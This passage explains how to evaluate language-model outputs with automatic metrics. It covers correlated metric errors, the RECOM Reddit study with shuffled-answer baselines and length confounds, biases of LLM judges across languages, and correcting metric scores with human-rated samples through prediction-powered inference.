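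Like token recall, FineSurE's completeness and conciseness scores do not directly measure whether the source supports a statement, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking (2026)* notes. In the conversation study, DeepSeek-R1 had slightly more unsupported facts than DeepSeek-V3 (4.3 percent against 3.8). The reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model had 6.1 percent, and the version that answers directly had 4.7 percent.

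## Reporting several metrics and checking them against people

Fact recall and token recall each measure one quality and miss others, so researchers often report several metrics together. In their review of automatic metrics, Oliva and colleagues recommend combining complementary ones, but the studies they cite give mixed support. On news summaries, a combination of ROUGE variants agreed with human judgement better than single variants did, though its accuracy was still limited. In a study of computer-generated code, none of the several combinations tested matched human judgement satisfactorily. A likely reason is that a second metric adds information only if its errors have a different cause from the first's.

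### Errors with a common cause

Suppose that $K$ metrics compare the same two systems, that each has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two metrics have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

Averaging five metrics cuts the error to 0.45σ if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but only to 0.92σ if $\rho = 0.8$. At $\rho = 0.8$, averaging more metrics can never bring the error below 0.89σ, so two metrics with unrelated errors (0.71σ) do better than a hundred with errors this correlated.

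Metrics that use the same reference often make the same errors. On the news summaries of 2022, ROUGE, BERTScore, MoverScore and QAEval all scored GPT-3 below the fine-tuned BRIO, although readers preferred GPT-3. The four metrics compare texts in very different ways, but all used the same reference summaries. A researcher who added them one at a time would have grown more confident in the wrong ranking.

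Using metrics that compare the output with different texts helps, but they can still make the same errors. For example, a copied passage can get full marks on both token recall and K-Precision.

### Side by side, by agreement or by average

Printing the scores side by side shows any conflict but leaves the decision to the reader, who may pick the metric that supports a favoured conclusion. Averaging gives one answer but hides the conflict. For the two invented Ottawa systems, the average of exact match, token F1 and token recall is 60 for the system with 60 correct answers and 31 for the one with 70. Exact match and token F1 both penalise full sentences, and together they outweigh token recall, which does not. The metrics whose scores vary most between systems also have the most influence on the average.

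A stricter rule is to call one system better only if every metric puts it first. Suppose two metrics each rank a pair of systems correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68 percent of pairs and are right about 94 percent of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are right only 80 percent of the time. The rule leaves the Ottawa systems unranked, which is better than ranking them wrongly, but it would have ranked GPT-3 and BRIO in the wrong order.

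When metrics conflict, counting how many favour each system is unreliable, because four metrics that share a weakness can all be wrong while a fifth is right. It is more useful to look for a reason one of them might be wrong, such as a difference in answer length, a flawed reference or a judge model scoring its own outputs. Reading a few dozen outputs on which the metrics disagree will often reveal the cause. If it does not, the scores do not establish which system is better, and people need to judge a sample.

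### Real answers, random answers and model rankings

A conflict between metrics can also mean that the systems hardly differ. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested for this with 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, where people ask for opinions and stories. Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words, and the replies people had posted served as references. The median question had 14 replies. For BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the researchers kept each answer's highest score against any single reply.

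They measured two properties of each metric, validity and discrimination. Validity, in their terms, is how well the metric separates real answers from random ones. To measure it, they scored each model's answers a second time after shuffling them, so that every answer was compared with the replies to a different question. Shuffling leaves length and style unchanged but removes the connection in content. Discrimination is how far the metric separates one model from another. They measured both with Cohen's $d$, an average difference divided by a standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

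The table shows average scores in percent. BERTScore precision is rescaled to make its narrow range easier to read. Cosine similarity compares a single vector for the whole answer with one for the whole reply.

| Model | Words per answer | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore precision | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 22.10 | 3.78 | 21.1 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 22.63 | 3.73 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 29.0 |
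| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 21.67 | 2.69 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 28.6 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 21.09 | 2.26 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 22.04 | 2.50 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| Shuffled answers (average) | – | 16.56 | 1.52 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 |

Falcon leads on BLEU-1 by half a point, but Qwen leads on BLEU-4 by 0.05. Neither lead means much, since the largest difference between any two models on BLEU-1 has an effect size $d$ below 0.14. With this many questions, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the researchers relied on effect sizes.

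Cosine similarity was best at telling real answers from shuffled ones ($d$ of about 2), but it gave all five models nearly the same score ($d$ below 0.1). BERTScore precision was weaker at spotting shuffled answers ($d$ of about 0.8) but seemed to separate the models well ($d$ up to 0.63).

Most of that separation came from answer length. The models' ranking on BERTScore precision runs almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. Qwen and Falcon, which gave the shortest answers, also take the top two places on every BLEU and ROUGE score, probably because a short answer can closely match one short reply. Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each score from the answer's word count, then compared the models on the part of the score that length didn't predict. The largest difference between models on BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09, while the largest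 difference on MoverScore barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34. This correction may remove too much, because if people prefer short answers on Reddit, the regression would count that preference as a length effect.

Nobody rated the answers, so the differences may be small because the metrics are insensitive or because the five models are about equally good. Passing the test with shuffled answers is only a minimum requirement. It shows that a metric responds to the topic of an answer, but a dull answer and a good one on the same topic could still score alike.

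### What the earlier version of the study ranked

Four months earlier, the same team had ranked models without such a floor in the headline results. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on Reddit questions from the same month, using a single reference for each question. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models, had written each reference by summarizing the replies.

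BLEU-1 ranged from 0.57 percent for Gemma2-9B to 7.58 percent for Llama, and Mistral led on BLEU-4, ROUGE and the measures of meaning. A terse model could get a very low BLEU score just because its answers are short, since a reference that summarises a whole discussion is probably much longer than a direct answer. If a reference is five times as long as the answer, BLEU's brevity penalty is $e^{1-5}$, or 0.018, so BLEU cannot exceed 1.8 percent even if every word matches.

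All four models had a cosine similarity above 99 percent, which Krishnappa and colleagues interpreted as nearly perfect agreement in meaning. The later study casts doubt on that interpretation. BERTScore F1 was between 83.3 and 84.8 in the earlier study, while answers to different questions averaged 84.2 in the later one. These scores are not strictly comparable, because choosing the best of many replies raises the score of a mismatched answer. Still, a high similarity score means little unless we know what unrelated text would score.

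The later study used the original replies as references instead of the machine-written summaries. This removed Llama's possible advantage, but the replies include jokes and anecdotes, so their quality as references is very uneven.

### LLM judges have biases of their own

An LLM judge needs no reference, so its errors may differ from those of an overlap metric, which makes it a useful second check. But Oliva and colleagues list several known biases, including preferences for long answers and for text familiar to the judging model, which can favour the model's own output. Judges also give different scores when the prompt changes, even if it asks about the same quality.

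For the Reddit answers, Krishnappa and colleagues chose three judges from developers that had built none of the five models. The judges rated how relevant each answer was to the question and how well it reflected the replies. Models with longer answers scored higher on relevance but lower on BERTScore. Ratings of how well the answers reflected the replies barely differed between models ($d$ of at most 0.16).

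The three judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for reflecting the replies. But half of the items were shuffled answers, which any competent judge would mark down. Most of the agreement probably comes from telling shuffled answers from unshuffled ones, so it is weak evidence that the judges could rank the models correctly.

Judges also differ in ways that depend on the language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six language models grade the same software projects on 55 tasks, using judging prompts in eight languages. In 7 of the 15 possible pairs of judges, one gave higher scores than the other in some languages and lower scores in others. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points below them in Spanish. The study ranked the judges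 by how generously they scored and did not rank the systems they graded. Its results mean that scores from different judges or in different languages are not comparable, and that no fixed adjustment for a strict judge will work in every language.

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human ratings. Let $a$ be one judge's average score in one language, $J$ the same judge's average over all languages, $L$ the average of all judges in that language, and $G$ the average of everything. From each of the judge's scores in that language they subtract

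$$e = a - (J + L - G).$$

The term in brackets is the average expected from the judge's general generosity and the language alone, so $e$ is the part specific to that judge in that language. If judge A averages 80 in English and 60 in Spanish, and judge B averages 60 in both, the correction changes A's averages to 75 and 65 and B's to 65 and 55. A is then 10 points more generous than B in both languages.

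The correction makes the judges consistent, but not necessarily accurate. If all of them mark Spanish answers too harshly, it leaves that error in place. Still, the researchers report that it raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7 to 76.6 percent on a separate dataset. The formula alone cannot explain this gain, because the corrections within each language add up to zero across the judges, leaving the panel's average unchanged. The test counted ties as disagreements, which may account for some of the difference.

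### Cases in which word overlap does well

More complex metrics do not always match human judgement better. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had people mark errors in short summaries of what is special about a hotel. Simple word overlap had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human judgements and often did better than more complex methods applied to kinds of text they were not built for. Language models were unreliable judges because they tended to mark far too many errors or far too few.

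The task probably helped, because a hotel summary has to stay faithful to a given set of facts, such as a rooftop pool, and there are few good ways to word each one. The study therefore does not contradict the results for news summaries, where a good writer can choose both the facts and the wording.

Oliva and colleagues describe a similar result for computer code in a 2023 study. Exact match and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) correlated best with human evaluations, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 were poor at detecting whether the code worked correctly. Researchers have to check whether a metric suits each task, which requires some human ratings.

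### Correcting a score with a human sample

People can rate a few hundred outputs even when they cannot rate ten thousand. The ratings can do more than test the metric, because they also measure its average error, which researchers can then subtract. Let $m_i$ be the metric's score for output $i$ of one system, and let $h_i$ be the human score. With $N$ outputs in total and a random sample of $n$ that people have rated, the corrected estimate is

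$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - m_i).$$

The sum on the left is the metric's average score over all the outputs, and the sum on the right is the average amount by which the metric's scores were lower than people's. Statisticians call methods of this kind prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a chat model answers 10,000 questions in full sentences, and token F1 averages 0.233. People check 200 of the answers and accept 140 of them. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, F1 on those 200 is lower than the human score by an average of 0.467. Adding this difference to the overall F1 gives 0.233 + 0.467 = 0.70, an estimate that about 70 percent of all the answers are correct. This corrects F1's large underestimate without anyone having to know its cause.

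If people check a random sample of the answers, the estimate is unbiased however bad the metric is, because the metric's average error appears once in each sum and cancels. If they check only the answers on which two metrics disagree, the correction will describe those answers and may be wrong for the rest.

The 200 human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 0.70, so the metric only makes the estimate more precise. Assume, as in the Ottawa example, that every correct answer has an F1 of 1/3 and every wrong one has 0. The 95 percent margin of error is then 6.4 percentage points for the human sample alone and 4.2 for the corrected estimate. Multiplying the metric by a well-chosen factor $\lambda$ in both sums lowers the margin further. Here the best factor is about 3, which makes the scaled F1 match the human verdict and reduces the margin to 0.9 points. No real metric matches human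 verdicts this closely, but the example shows that a badly biased metric can still be useful as long as it rises and falls with human judgement.

The corrected score can only be as good as the human ratings. If people prefer longer summaries whatever their content, longer summaries will also get higher corrected scores.

### A separate correction for each system

The correction has to be estimated separately for every system in the comparison. In the Ottawa example, the system that replies in one word has an F1 of 0.60 and needs no correction, because its F1 equals its accuracy. Adding the chat model's correction of 0.467 to that score would imply that 107 percent of its answers are correct. Adding the average of the two corrections, 0.233, to both scores would put the one-word system at 0.83 and the chat model at 0.47, the same wrong order as before. Adding the same number to both scores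 leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the comparison stays biased.

Changing a model's prompt can also require a new correction. In the 2023 question-answering study, reusing the old exact-match correction for InstructGPT after adding examples to its prompt would have overrated the model by 17 points.

Comparing two systems also takes more ratings than scoring one. With 200 human verdicts for each Ottawa system and no metric, the margin of error for the difference is about 9.3 points if the verdicts are independent, just under the true difference of 10. With a separate F1 correction for each system, the margin is about 4.4 points.

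### Which metrics save the most ratings

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how much real metrics help in translation. They used six datasets from the WMT contests of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 automatic metrics. Their estimate averages the metric over only the outputs that people had not rated, which makes little difference when these far outnumber the rated ones.

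For two systems, let $Y_1 - Y_2$ be the difference in human scores on the same input and $F_1 - F_2$ the difference in metric scores. If there are many unrated outputs, the share of human ratings that a metric saves is approximately

$$\text{Corr}(Y_1 - Y_2,\; F_1 - F_2)^2.$$

A correlation of 0.4 therefore cuts the number of ratings needed by 16 percent, with no loss of precision. The table shows this saving, averaged over all pairs of systems, for the best metric on each dataset and for two overlap metrics.

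| Dataset | Best metric | Saved by the best metric | Saved by chrF | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

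Even the best metric saves less than a fifth of the human work, and BLEU saves almost none. Learned metrics usually do better than overlap metrics, but on Czech–Ukrainian, the overlap metric chrF saved more work than the learned metric XCOMET (6.3 percent) or an LLM judge (6.9 percent).

A metric can rank systems well and still do little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. On Japanese–English, BLEU's average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the average human scores, yet using BLEU saved only 1.6 percent of the ratings. The correction depends on scores for single inputs, which can be mostly noise even when averages over many inputs agree.

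Gao and colleagues also tested how reliable the results were without human ratings. They used an LLM judge called GEMBA to estimate the difference between two systems and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from its scores alone. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30 percent of them contained the difference that people had found. Scoring more outputs with GEMBA would have narrowed the intervals without making them more accurate. When the researchers used human ratings to correct the intervals, close to 95 percent contained the difference people had found, and they were narrower than intervals calculated from the human ratings alone.

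The researchers recommend having people rate both systems on the same inputs. Using separate inputs for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11 to 167 percent, depending on the dataset. They also warn against very small samples. In simulations with only 20 rated inputs and no real difference between the systems, the standard significance test found a difference in up to 12.3 percent of cases, instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of the differences many times to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5 percent.
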